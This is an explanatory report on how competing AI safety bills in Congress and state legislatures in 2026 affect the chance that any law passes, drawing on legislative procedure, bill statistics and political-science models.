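# Competing AI Safety Bills and Their Effect on Passage

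## What are competing AI safety bills, and what does it take to pass one?

Competing AI safety bills are proposals that address the same dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) but could not all become law together, or that their backers treat as alternatives. The United States Congress had several before it in September 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted the largest AI developers to publish safety plans. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Other members wanted a compulsory "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). No bill seemed to have "a critical mass of support", according to Roll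 Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Having many competing bills might make a law less likely by splitting lawmakers who agree that something should pass but disagree on what. It might also make one more likely if each new bill keeps the subject in the news and gives drafters better text to borrow. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the most capable AI systems, while a few states had, so there is at least some variation to help determine which effect is stronger.

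### What the bills require

Most bills that mention AI deal with particular uses, such as faked images, hiring or chatbots for children. A frontier AI safety bill instead applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Drafters identify these companies by the computing power used in training, revenue or research spending. These bills usually address catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass casualties or very large damage. The thresholds for both terms differ from bill to bill, so two bills that use the same terms can cover different companies and different accidents.

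The core duty is to publish a safety framework, which explains how the company tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The company must also report serious incidents to a regulator, such as a loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). California and New York enacted laws along these lines in 2025 (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). Illinois legislators added a yearly outside audit in their 2026 bill. Without outside evaluation, a company judges for itself whether it has followed the plan it wrote. Penalties are usually fines sought by an attorney general or a federal agency.

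Some proposals go well beyond this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would create a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and let the federal government block a model's release.

### The route through Congress

That Senate text was still a discussion draft in September 2026, under negotiation and not yet introduced. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill alone, and allies often introduce matching texts, called companion bills, in the House and the Senate.

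Each bill then goes to a committee with jurisdiction over its subject. Several committees have jurisdiction over AI. A bill that regulates companies usually goes to a commerce committee, and one that creates a right to sue goes to a judiciary committee. Two bills that address the same danger can therefore go to different committees, and each chair can advance or block only one of them. A chair who wants to advance a bill schedules a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters in September 2026 that his committee was "working hard" on a possible AI markup, but that he did not know whether the two parties would agree, Roll Call reported.

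Clearing committee does not guarantee a bill a vote. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Leaders of the majority party decide what the House takes up, and the Senate majority leader has a similar but weaker power. AI bills also compete with all other business for limited time. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026), quoting Politico, reported that on November 30 members had less than three weeks to avert a government shutdown and deal with the defense bill, the farm bill, nominations, permitting, college athletics and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress.

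Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, which opponents can otherwise prolong indefinitely (the filibuster). Neither party held 60 seats in the 119th Congress, which runs from January 2025 to January 2027, so an ordinary AI bill needed votes from both. Tax and spending measures can instead pass by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. The Fulcrum counted the 2025 reconciliation act among the most controversial bills ever enacted. A bill can also pass by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to try this for a kill switch bill in September 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that he thought it the only feasible idea in the near term and was unsure whether anyone would object.

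The two chambers must then agree on identical text. Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026) describes a recent example, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it with substitute text on November 19, 2026, the House accepted the Senate's version 249 to 176 on December 1, and the president signed it two days later. If the president had vetoed it, an override would have required a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

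Because opportunities for each of these steps are scarce, leaders tend to choose one bill to move, called the vehicle, and attach other proposals to it. An omnibus is a large bill that combines many separate measures so that they pass or fail together. The annual defense act often combines measures in a similar way, and The Fulcrum counted 1,259 pages in the 2025 act. A proposal can therefore fail under its own bill number and still become law as part of another bill, which makes it a hitchhiker bill.

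### What happens to state law

Congress also has to decide how a federal AI law would affect state laws already in force. Preemption means that a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. States may set stricter rules if the federal standard is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling. A moratorium bans state regulation for a set period, with or without a federal standard in its place. Brennen notes that a group of Republican senators proposed an AI moratorium in 2025 as part of budget reconciliation, and that the Senate rejected it. The Obernolte-Trahan bill would preempt state laws on AI development for three years while imposing federal duties on developers.

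Companies object to having to follow differing state laws, which they call a patchwork. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026) argues on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that differences in states' definitions, obligations and enforcement raise costs and legal uncertainty. The association wants "a consistent national approach". When an industry supports a federal law to escape stricter or inconsistent state laws, the strategy is called defensive preemption.

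A senator who values state AI laws gives something up by voting for a federal ceiling that preempts them, because those laws are part of the status quo, the law as it stands if no bill passes. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has said that she opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. On this point, she is a conditional supporter, meaning a legislator who backs a law only if it contains or omits a particular provision.

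### How a state legislature differs

State legislatures follow the same basic steps, usually with a shorter calendar and fewer points where a bill can stall. Few have anything like the Senate's 60-vote rule, and in many states one party holds the governorship and both chambers. In a 105-day session in 2025, members of the Washington State Legislature introduced 1,905 bills and passed 423, according to the legislature's *Statistical Summary 2025* (2025). The governor vetoed one bill outright and used a partial veto, which the president does not have, on nine others.

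A bill's odds of becoming law vary widely between states. Van Erven (2026), in *2026 State Session Recap Report*, found that 69.7% of bills introduced in Colorado had become law by August 17, 2026, compared with 1.1% in Minnesota. These figures are only roughly comparable, since Colorado's covers one year's bills and Minnesota's follows the bills of 2025 into a second year. They also reflect different rules on introduction, as Colorado limits how many bills each member may introduce, so members have to choose. In 21 states, all bills left over at the end of the year die, while about half the states let bills carry over into a second year.

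### Substitutes, complements and blocking bills

Some bills on the same subject are substitutes. The GUARD Act and the CHAT Act, both listed in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), would each require AI chatbots to verify their users' ages. If either passed, there would be much less reason to pass the other, and their sponsors have to hope that colleagues don't split their support between the two.

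Other bills are complements, meaning that both can pass and each may be more useful with the other in force. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report AI security flaws or violations, which would help a regulator learn whether a company was following its safety framework. Obernolte sponsors it in the House, as well as the bill with Trahan. Legislatures can pass many complements in one session because they don't have to choose between them. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists bills from a single California session that apply to employers, advertisers, healthcare providers, chatbot companies and attorneys, among others.

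Legislators can also offer a bill to block another. The 2025 moratorium is a clear case because its whole purpose was to stop states from regulating. Motive is usually harder to establish. The RISE Act would give some AI developers immunity from civil suits, while the AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue them. Their opposing aims do not show that either sponsor meant to stop the other bill. A weak bill can also block a strong one if it lets members vote for something and then drop the issue. Its text will look just like that of an ordinary substitute.

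These relations change as bills move. The SAFE BOTs Act, another chatbot bill, might have competed with a House package on children's online safety but became part of it. Compatible measures can also come into conflict. A federal testing program and a state audit law can operate side by side until someone adds a preemption clause to the federal bill that would displace the state law.

### How many bills become law

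Few bills of any kind get through Congress. Using data from GovTrack, a site that tracks legislation, TribLive projected in early 2026 that members of the 119th Congress would introduce more than 23,000 measures and enact about 130. *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (DeSilver, 2026) counted 121 laws by mid-October, the second-lowest total at that point in four decades. The act signed on December 3 was the 155th, slightly more than projected, but fewer than one measure in a hundred had become law.

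The previous Congress enacted more than half of its laws in roughly its last eleven weeks. It had enacted 106 by the same point in October and finished with 274, according to Legis1. A bill that looks dead in September may therefore still pass.

There is no full count of federal AI bills for 2026. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists 107 for 2024, and *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, September 2026) reports dozens in the two chambers. As of June 2026, a selective tracker by the law firm Steptoe listed one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without consent, including AI-made fakes.

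The states have been much busier. MultiState, a firm that monitors state legislation, has published bill totals in its *2025 State of State AI Policy* and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026*. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI.

| Period | Source | AI bills introduced | AI bills enacted |
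|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | MultiState | 634 | 99 |
| 2025 | MultiState | 1,208 | 144 |
| 2025, private-sector AI only | FPF | 210 | 20 |
| 2026, to March | MultiState | 1,561 | – |
| 2026, to July 1 | Brennen | – | 109 |

By MultiState's count, about 16% of state AI bills became law in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The firm puts the average for state bills of all kinds at under 15%, so AI bills do not seem especially unlikely to pass. Very few of them concern frontier safety, however. Only 28 of the 144 laws of 2025 put specific mandates on private developers or deployers of AI, while 67 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Deepfakes remained a common subject of bills in 2026. The Free State Foundation (2026) reported 188 bills on them in 38 states by March.

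### Why dead bills do not show that rivalry killed them

State legislators had introduced more AI bills by March 2026 than in all of 2025, yet Brennen counted 109 new laws by July 1, against 121 by the same date a year earlier. The figures so far are what one would expect if competing bills hindered each other. Brennen raises a different explanation, federal pressure on the states, and finds no simple pattern in which states held back.

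The share of bills that pass is misleading partly because several bills can address the same problem. If ten bills address one problem and one passes, nine have failed even though a law addressing the problem has passed. Companion bills also lower the pass rate, because at most one of each pair needs to become law, and a hitchhiker bill counts as a failure even though its text is in force. Where unfinished bills expire each December, a sponsor who tries again adds a second bill to the total for the same idea. To judge how competing bills affect passage, the chance that any law passes on a given problem matters more than the share of bills that pass.

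Even if the success rate were low without these distortions, that would not show why bills fail. Legislators write many bills about prominent, contested subjects, and contested subjects are hard to legislate on regardless of the number of bills. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-regulate", and President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president. A safety bill with no rivals would have met the same resistance.

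Nor do new subjects with many bills clearly do worse than old ones. Van Erven takes the small number of digital laws, 2.1% of enactments in the 15 states that enacted the most, as a sign that introductions in emerging fields run years ahead of laws. But the success rates in the same analysis run only from 20% to 36% across all policy areas, so digital bills in those states cannot have fared much worse than the rest. (California, the most active state on digital policy, is not among the 15.)

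Better evidence that rivalry hurts passage would be legislators who would have voted for one bill if another had not been available, or a chair who held a bill back to wait for a competing draft. Evidence that rivalry helps would be a provision that moved from a failed bill into a successful one, or a sponsor who won votes by adopting a rival's idea. Finding either kind requires looking at particular bills and their supporters, because the totals don't include this information.

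## How could rival bills lower or raise the chance of a law?

Legislators vote yes or no on each bill that reaches the floor, so a senator who likes two rival bills can vote for both. This differs from an election in which each voter has only one vote, where two similar candidates can divide their supporters and let a less popular candidate win. If rivalry between bills prevents a law, it has to do so in some way other than splitting the vote.

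### Two bills that fail with or without each other

Suppose the Senate is considering two AI safety bills. Bill A sets a federal floor, which states may exceed, and bill B sets a ceiling, which they may not. If neither passes, existing state laws stay in force. The 100 senators fall into five groups:

| Senators | Ranking | Vote on A | Vote on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A, then B, then nothing | Yes | Yes |
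| 15 | B, then A, then nothing | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | A, then nothing, then B | Yes | No |
| 25 | B, then nothing, then A | No | Yes |
| 20 | Nothing | No | No |

Each bill gets 55 votes, five short of the 60 it needs. No law passes, although 80 senators prefer at least one of the bills to nothing.

If B's sponsors withdraw it, A still gets 55 votes. The 15 senators who prefer B but accept A were already voting for A, and the 25 who accept only B still vote no. The obstacle remains the 50 conditional supporters, who would rather have no law than the other side's law.

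If senators voted only for their favorite bill, as people do in an election, each bill would get 40 votes. Withdrawing B would then raise A's total to 55, which would still not be enough.

With these preferences, either bill would pass a legislature that needs only a simple majority, so the same disagreement should be less of an obstacle in most states. In the Senate, a third bill might pass even though A and B fail. If it kept the 30 flexible senators and won over 15 from each group of 25, it would get 60 votes. A bill with a ceiling that expires after a few years might win that many. Withdrawing A or B would not produce a law in this example, because the remaining bill would still fall short of 60.

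Two Senate votes on December 11, 2025 resembled the example. Axios' *Senate rejects rival Obamacare bills* (2025) reported that a Democratic plan to extend health insurance subsidies for three years failed with 51 votes in favor and 48 against, and that a Republican plan to pay money into health savings accounts failed by the same margin. Four Republicans voted for the Democratic plan, and one Republican, Rand Paul, voted against both, according to News From The States. So 98 of the 99 senators who voted supported at least one plan, but only four supported both, and withdrawing one plan would have done almost nothing to help the other pass.

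The figure of 98 probably overstates how many senators wanted a law. WHYY's *Senate rejects extension of health care subsidies* pointed out that senators knew both bills would fail. Voting for a bill that will fail has few consequences, so a senator may do it only to stand with the party. Votes on bills that could pass are better evidence of what legislators would accept.

### Veto players

Political scientists use the idea of a veto player to explain why majorities fail to get what they want. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In the United States, the president and the two chambers of Congress are veto players. In countries with coalition governments, so are the governing parties.

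Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally. Unity matters because when the members of a chamber disagree among themselves, there are more deals that some majority of them would accept.

A proposal can pass if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. The set of such proposals is called the winset. In the example, any 41 senators can block a bill, so neither A nor B is in the winset, though the compromise might be. Introducing another bill does not change which proposals are in the winset, but the new bill might be one of them.

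In this simple picture, rival bills can only help. They could lower the chance of a law through factors the picture leaves out, such as legislators' limited time or their hope of a better deal later. A rival bill could also add a veto player, such as a second committee whose chair must agree.

The theory also gives a reason for caution about the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers. Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a letter that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), which would still be four short of 60. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would also have to survive a presidential veto. A law would therefore need support from some Republicans, and from either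 the president or two-thirds of each chamber.

### When each camp waits for the other

If the five groups instead had 30, 30, 15, 15 and 10 senators, 60 senators would accept either bill. Each bill would get 75 votes if all senators voted for every bill they preferred to no law, so it seems a law should pass easily.

However, a senator who prefers B might vote against A in the hope of passing B later. Suppose each camp of 30 values its own bill at 1, the other camp's bill at 0.6 and no law at 0. A camp that holds out gets its own bill with some probability *p* and otherwise no law, so holding out is worth *p* on average. It holds out if it thinks *p* is above 0.6, the value of accepting the other bill now.

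If both camps put their chances at 0.65, both hold out, and each bill fails with 45 votes. A camp doesn't need to be unanimous to block a bill, because 16 defectors would cut its support from 75 votes to 59.

In this case, the rival bill is the obstacle to A. If B had no chance of passing, its supporters would be comparing 0.6 with 0, and they would vote for A. But withdrawing B for the rest of the session might not be enough, since any member can introduce it again. Its supporters' votes depend on whether they still expect to win with B, and they can expect that even when no such bill is pending.

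At least one camp must also be too optimistic. Only one of the two bills can win, so their chances cannot add up to more than 1, but the camps' estimates add up to 1.3. Better information, such as a reliable count of votes, could end this kind of standoff.

Camps can also wait without making any such mistake. Suppose each camp values its own bill at 1 and the rival bill at 0.6, and expects the next election to decide which one passes, so the loser gets the rival bill rather than nothing. Suppose also that the delay reduces the value of any law by a tenth. With an even chance of winning, waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.72 to each camp. Accepting the rival bill today is worth only 0.6, so both camps wait. An immediate compromise worth 0.8 to each would be better for both, if someone could draft one.

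Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, developed a fuller model of how delay can happen without anyone making a mistake. In their model, governments with unsustainable deficits put off tax increases that everyone agrees are necessary because the two sides are in a war of attrition, each putting up with a bad situation in the hope that the other will give in first.

In the model there are two groups. The one that gives in pays a share α of the new taxes, which is more than half, and the other pays the rest. Until then, both suffer from inflation and other costs of the deficit. Each group knows how much the delay hurts it but not how much it hurts the other. A group gives in when this condition holds:

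*h* × (2α − 1) / *r* = γ × (θ + ½ − α)

On the left, *h* is the rate at which the other group is likely to give in at that moment, and (2α − 1)/*r* measures the gain from winning, where *r* is the interest rate. The right side is what the group loses by waiting a moment longer. This loss depends on θ, the harm the group suffers from the government's emergency financing, and on γ, the share of spending that the government pays for this way.

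Groups that suffer more give in sooner. As time passes and neither gives in, each learns that the other is more patient than it might have been. If the burden is split equally (α = ½), neither group gains by waiting, so they settle at once. The more unequal the split, the longer they wait. The delay also depends on uncertainty, because if both knew which group suffered more, that group would give in immediately.

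The model also allows a standoff that never ends by itself. If the loser would pay 70% of the new taxes, a group with θ below 0.2 always prefers waiting to giving in.

France in the 1920s is one of Alesina and Drazen's main examples. In 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes instead, and Socialists wanted a tax on capital. Parliament rejected the proposal, and 18 months of inaction followed while inflation rose sharply. Raymond Poincaré's government stabilized the budget in 1926 with a program much like the one it had tried in 1924.

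Rival AI bills fit parts of this model well. Giving in means voting for the other camp's bill, and the unequal burden corresponds to the gap between the value a camp places on its own bill (1) and on the rival bill (0.6). If amendments raised the rival bill's value to 0.7, camps that put their chance of winning at 0.65 would stop holding out. Rivalry should therefore do less harm when the bills are more similar.

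The harm from waiting is harder to apply to AI. A growing deficit hurts people in ways they can see, whereas a legislator who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe may see little harm in another year without a law. A serious accident could change that legislator's mind. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) found that governments were more likely to stabilize their budgets during crises and soon after taking office. The model also assumes that both sides want reform eventually, so it doesn't fit senators who want no law at all and benefit from every delay.

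If camps were holding out for better terms, legislators would probably reject a bill they had called an improvement on the status quo and talk about what they could get after the next election. They might later accept terms close to those they had refused.

There were some signs in 2026 that Democrats were holding out until they had a majority. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in June that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft. A panel of House Democrats was considering which AI policies to take up if the party won a majority. After the party won, AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) described plans for many new bills from January 2027. But Democrats may simply have disliked the draft. Showing that they were holding out would require evidence that they would have accepted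 the draft if they had expected to stay in the minority.

### Other ways rivalry could hurt

**Scarce time.** Leaders can bring only a few contested bills to the floor, and sponsors and their staff can negotiate only so many texts. Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (September 2026) that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their bill. Everett and Gold judged that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut".

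AI bills can run short of time even without rivalry between them. Roll Call reported that Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, said he did not see a solution ready for a vote and pointed to the tight schedule and other priorities. A single AI bill would have faced the same competition from those priorities. If rival AI bills were using up the time, one would probably lose its slot to another, or a committee would use its only available markup on a bill that then failed while a more popular one waited.

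Rival bills could lower the chance of a law by giving power over the same danger to different agencies. The Obernolte-Trahan bill would make the Commerce Department responsible for AI safety, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department test models. A kill switch bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Different congressional committees oversee these departments, and a chair might prefer no law to one that gives the subject to another committee.

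Two plans from late 2026 would add a committee for AI. Hickenlooper's letter suggested a Senate select committee to work alongside the existing ones. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, proposed a bipartisan joint committee of the two chambers and also wanted existing committees to oversee the industry, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*.

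In Tsebelis's terms, a new committee makes passage harder if bills need its approval as well as everyone else's. It could make passage easier if it took over the subject from several committee chairs, or if it only drafted a bill they could all accept.

The clearest sign of a turf dispute would be a bill that had enough votes but stalled while two committee chairs argued over who should handle it. Another sign would be a chair whose objections faded after getting a share of the credit or authority. Arguments over which agency should be in charge are weaker evidence, because they can be about policy substance. For example, Roll Call reported that Trahan said at an event in Washington that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than bury it inside the national security agencies.

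Rival bills can lower the chance of a law by giving leaders an excuse to wait. A leader who opposes a law, or doesn't want to upset colleagues by choosing between their bills, can say that members need to agree on one first. Sometimes that is true. Once the sponsors do agree, a leader who was really waiting for agreement should schedule a vote, while one who was making excuses is likely to set another condition.

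Rival bills can also help each party avoid blame for inaction, since it can vote for its own bill and blame the other party when that bill fails. The health care votes of 2025 fit this description fairly well.

It is less clear that political leaders needed an excuse for inaction on AI in September 2026, since Speaker Johnson and President Trump openly opposed regulation. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, however, was working on his own bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He told reporters that he would see "if it gets any traction". His caution might have been an excuse, since he had more control over the Senate's schedule than anyone else, but it might also have been realistic, since he couldn't supply 60 votes by himself.

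Groups that want AI regulation may spend some of their limited money and staff time fighting each other's bills. Their disagreement also makes it easier for an undecided legislator to vote no. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the Obernolte-Trahan draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, some other safety advocates also disliked the bill because of its preemption provision.

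These groups might have opposed the bill even without a rival bill, so their opposition does not show that rivalry hurt its chances. Better evidence would be a group that had supported a modest bill and dropped it when a stronger one appeared, or legislators who gave the advocates' disagreement as their reason for not signing on.

### How rivalry could help

Rival bills could raise the chance of a law by drawing attention to AI safety. A new bill gives journalists something to report and its sponsors a reason to ask for hearings. Several bills from different parts of both parties can also show leaders that concern is widespread. This could matter a lot for a subject that most legislators would otherwise ignore.

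It is hard to tell whether rival bills draw attention to AI safety, because attention also leads to bills. In September 2026 members of Congress were responding to the AI industry's warnings about its own most capable models, so public alarm came before many of the proposals. If bills create attention, news coverage and hearings should increase after a bill is introduced, even when there has been no accident or warning. To help a bill pass, the attention would also have to reach the people who decide what gets a vote. On September 15, the day Roll Call described bipartisan concern about AI, several Republican senators said that AI regulation had not been discussed in depth at their weekly policy lunch.

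When a bill fails, another sponsor can reuse its definitions, thresholds and enforcement procedures, and can learn which provisions attract opposition. Sponsors can also reuse their own text. Senators Thune and Klobuchar saved some work by building their new bill on one they had got through committee in the previous Congress.

Comparing successive versions could reveal distinctive passages that moved between the camps' bills, and the evidence would be stronger if the rival's supporters then signed on. Similar wording alone is weaker evidence, because a war of attrition can also end with an old plan passing almost unchanged, as it did in France. In that case, the plan passes because legislators have changed their minds or run out of patience, not because anyone has improved it.

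A bill that seems extreme by itself may seem moderate next to a more extreme one. This is known as the radical flank effect. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence could make a bill requiring companies to publish safety plans seem modest, and companies might support it to prevent the ban.

A radical bill, such as a ban, could also make a milder bill less likely to pass. Opponents might present the milder bill as the first step toward a ban, and some supporters of the ban might refuse to settle for less. If the radical bill were helping, we would expect some opponents of the milder bill to switch to supporting it as the radical one gained support, and to give that as their reason. If it were hurting, we would expect opponents to quote the radical bill when attacking the milder one. Continued opposition to both bills would be weak evidence either way.

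**Better drafting.** Before legislators can act on a problem, somebody has to write a workable proposal, which takes time and expertise. In *Policy-Development Monopolies*, Hirsch and Shotts analyze the case where only one actor, such as a well-funded interest group, can do this well. That actor can write proposals that serve its own interests and offer little to the people who have to enact them. In their 2015 paper, *Competitive Policy Development*, a rival drafter weakens this advantage and forces both to write proposals that are better for the decision-maker.

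In a simple model, a committee chair sits at position 0 on a left-right scale. The chair values a bill at its quality minus the square of its distance from 0, where quality means things everyone likes, such as low costs and rules that work. The chair can always use a basic centrist text worth 0, so a bill one step to the left needs quality above 1 to win. If a rival then offers a bill one step to the right with quality 2, that bill is worth 1 to the chair, and the bill on the left now needs quality above 2.

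*Productive Policy Competition and Asymmetric Extremism* (Hirsch 2023) extends this model to drafters who differ in ideology or skill. The more extreme drafter tends to write the more extreme bill, but also the better one, because that drafter cares more about winning. The chair always gains from having two drafters, but each drafter would prefer that the other stay out. All the work on the losing bill is wasted, because the model assumes that quality cannot move from one bill to another.

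If a sponsor can copy the best parts of a rival's bill, less work goes to waste, but sponsors also have less reason to do the work in the first place. In practice, probably only some parts of a bill can be reused. A definition of a frontier developer is easy to copy, but an enforcement system designed around a federal ceiling may be useless in a bill that sets a floor.

The chair in this model has no one else to persuade, so a better bill is not necessarily more likely to pass. *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2015) adds veto players, who can block change. If the status quo is near the center, drafters may decide that satisfying everyone is not worth the effort, and nothing changes. If it strongly favors one side, a skilled drafter on the other side may work much harder to write a bill that the veto players will accept. In the first example, bill A needed only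 five more votes, which a clearer or cheaper version might have won from senators who otherwise preferred no law.

If competition is improving the drafts, sponsors should revise their bills soon after a rival publishes, and the revisions should fix problems that both sides recognize. Counting the active bills would not show this. Hirsch and Shotts point out that a drafter may face no rival because it is the only one that badly wants change, and that the decision-maker can do very well in that situation.

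## What does research on legislatures and lobbying coalitions show?

No published study seems to have directly tested whether having more rival bills on a subject makes a law more or less likely. The closest research deals with related bills in Congress, and its results look different for a single bill than for all the bills on the same problem.

### Groups of related bills

*The Network of Proposed Bills in Congress Reveals both Productivity and Idleness* (Ryan, Sokhey and Wojcik) uses links recorded by the Congressional Research Service, whose staff note when two bills are identical, companions or otherwise related. An algorithm sorted the bills into clusters with more links within them than to bills outside. Each cluster is meant to represent one item on Congress's agenda.

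Among 206,720 bills from 1973 to 2010, those with more direct links to other bills were more likely to become law, probably because the bill used as the vehicle for a subject tends to have many links. But among bills with the same number of links, those in larger clusters were less likely to become law. Of the clusters that produced any law, 98% produced exactly one, so the bills in a cluster were mostly competing to be the one enacted.

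One example from this research is a moratorium on internet taxes that Congress extended in 2001. Members introduced seven versions in the Senate and three in the House. One would have extended the moratorium for five years and another would have made it permanent. A House subcommittee added the main provisions of one House bill to another, and the combined bill passed both chambers by voice vote. Nine of the ten bills failed, but the extension became law within the year. The sponsors mostly agreed on the direction of policy, so their bills were much easier to merge than two AI bills would be if one let states exceed federal standards and the other prohibited it.

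Until 1967, House members could not cosponsor a colleague's bill, so many introduced copies instead. Laband and Seals (2014), in *On the Importance of Inequality in Politics*, examined about 137,000 House bills from 1947 to 1968. About 10% passed the House, and a bill with ten extra copies was 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points less likely to pass. Laband and Seals think members introduced copies largely to compete for credit.

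Both papers give enough totals to work out how often a whole group of bills succeeded, if no group succeeded more than once:

| Data | Measure of success | Bills with no relatives | Each bill in a group | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laband and Seals, 1947–1968 | Passed the House | 12.3% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Ryan and colleagues, 2013–2014 | Became law | 2.2% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

In the older data, a bill with copies was much less likely to pass than a bill without any, but the idea behind it was slightly more likely to pass. In the newer data, 1,626 clusters of connected bills produced 190 laws, while 4,113 unconnected bills produced 92. These figures don't suggest that a problem addressed by several bills is less likely to get a law, but they also don't show that the extra bills helped.

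### The problem of salience

An issue that many people care about attracts more bills and puts more pressure on Congress to act. This can make competition between bills appear to help passage when it actually hurts it.

Suppose 100 prominent problems attract five rival bills each, and 100 obscure problems attract one bill each. Congress would pass a law on 40 of the prominent problems if each had a single bill, but rivalry reduces this to 30. It passes a law on 10 of the obscure problems. A researcher comparing these problems would find that those with rival bills are three times as likely to get a law, even though rivalry prevented ten laws.

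A researcher who compares bills will find that 6% of the rival bills passed, against 10% of the others. This gap overstates the harm from rivalry. Even if rivalry had done no harm, only 8% of the rival bills would have passed, because each success is divided among five bills.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because contested subjects attract many bills and are hard to legislate on regardless of how many bills there are. Both biases probably apply to AI safety, since public alarm has produced many bills and the parties disagree about preemption.

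Ryan and colleagues tried to account for salience by measuring how much space *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that covers Congress, gave each bill. They estimate that moving from a cluster of one to a cluster of five lowers a bill's chance of becoming law by about 42%. Five bills that each have 58% of a lone bill's chance would still be nearly three times as likely to produce a law as one bill alone. But press coverage captures only part of an issue's salience, and advancing also brings a bill more coverage.

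Members may also introduce related bills because they expect a law to pass and want to influence it. Republican leaders moved their 2017 tax bill through Congress quickly, yet it had 25 related bills. The recorded links between bills are also unreliable. The research service listed 13 bills as related to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, but *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) reports that five of them contributed nothing to its text.

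A better test would change the number of bills without changing how much people care about the subject. The House came close to this in 1978, when it removed a limit of 25 cosponsors per bill, so members no longer needed to introduce copies to show support. Ryan and colleagues count 9,464 bills linked to others in the Congress of 1977–1978 and 3,138 in the next. The number of laws fell much less, from 734 to 652, which suggests that the copies had neither helped nor hurt passage much. However, this is only one before-and-after comparison, and the copies were seldom real alternatives to each other.

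State legislatures would allow more comparisons of this kind, because some limit how many bills a member may introduce. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series* describes a dataset of 401,720 bills from 43 state legislatures. Its author used it to study bipartisanship and found that sponsors who attracted cosponsors from the other party tended to be more successful. The dataset ends in 2018, before the wave of AI bills. The totals for 2025 and 2026 from MultiState and Brennen cover AI, but they don't show which bills were rivals. To test the effect of rivalry, someone would first have to group the bills by the problem they address.

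### How committees choose among bills

Most bills die because a committee never takes them up. Political scientists call this stage winnowing. Krutz (*Issues and Institutions*, 2005) followed every bill in five policy areas in both chambers from 1991 to 1998. He argues that legislators cannot study thousands of bills, so they rely on cues. Bills did better when the sponsor was senior or put effort into promoting them, and the majority party strongly influenced which ones advanced. Proposals from the president did no better than ordinary bills.

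If committees rely on cues like these, a new AI bill from a junior member may hardly compete with the others, because the committee may never consider it. A rival bill from the committee's chair competes more strongly. Among the sets of identical bills that Laband and Seals studied, fewer than 5% of bills got out of committee, but a copy introduced by the committee's chair had about a 30% chance of getting out. A chair who introduced a copy also made the other copies less likely to pass the House.

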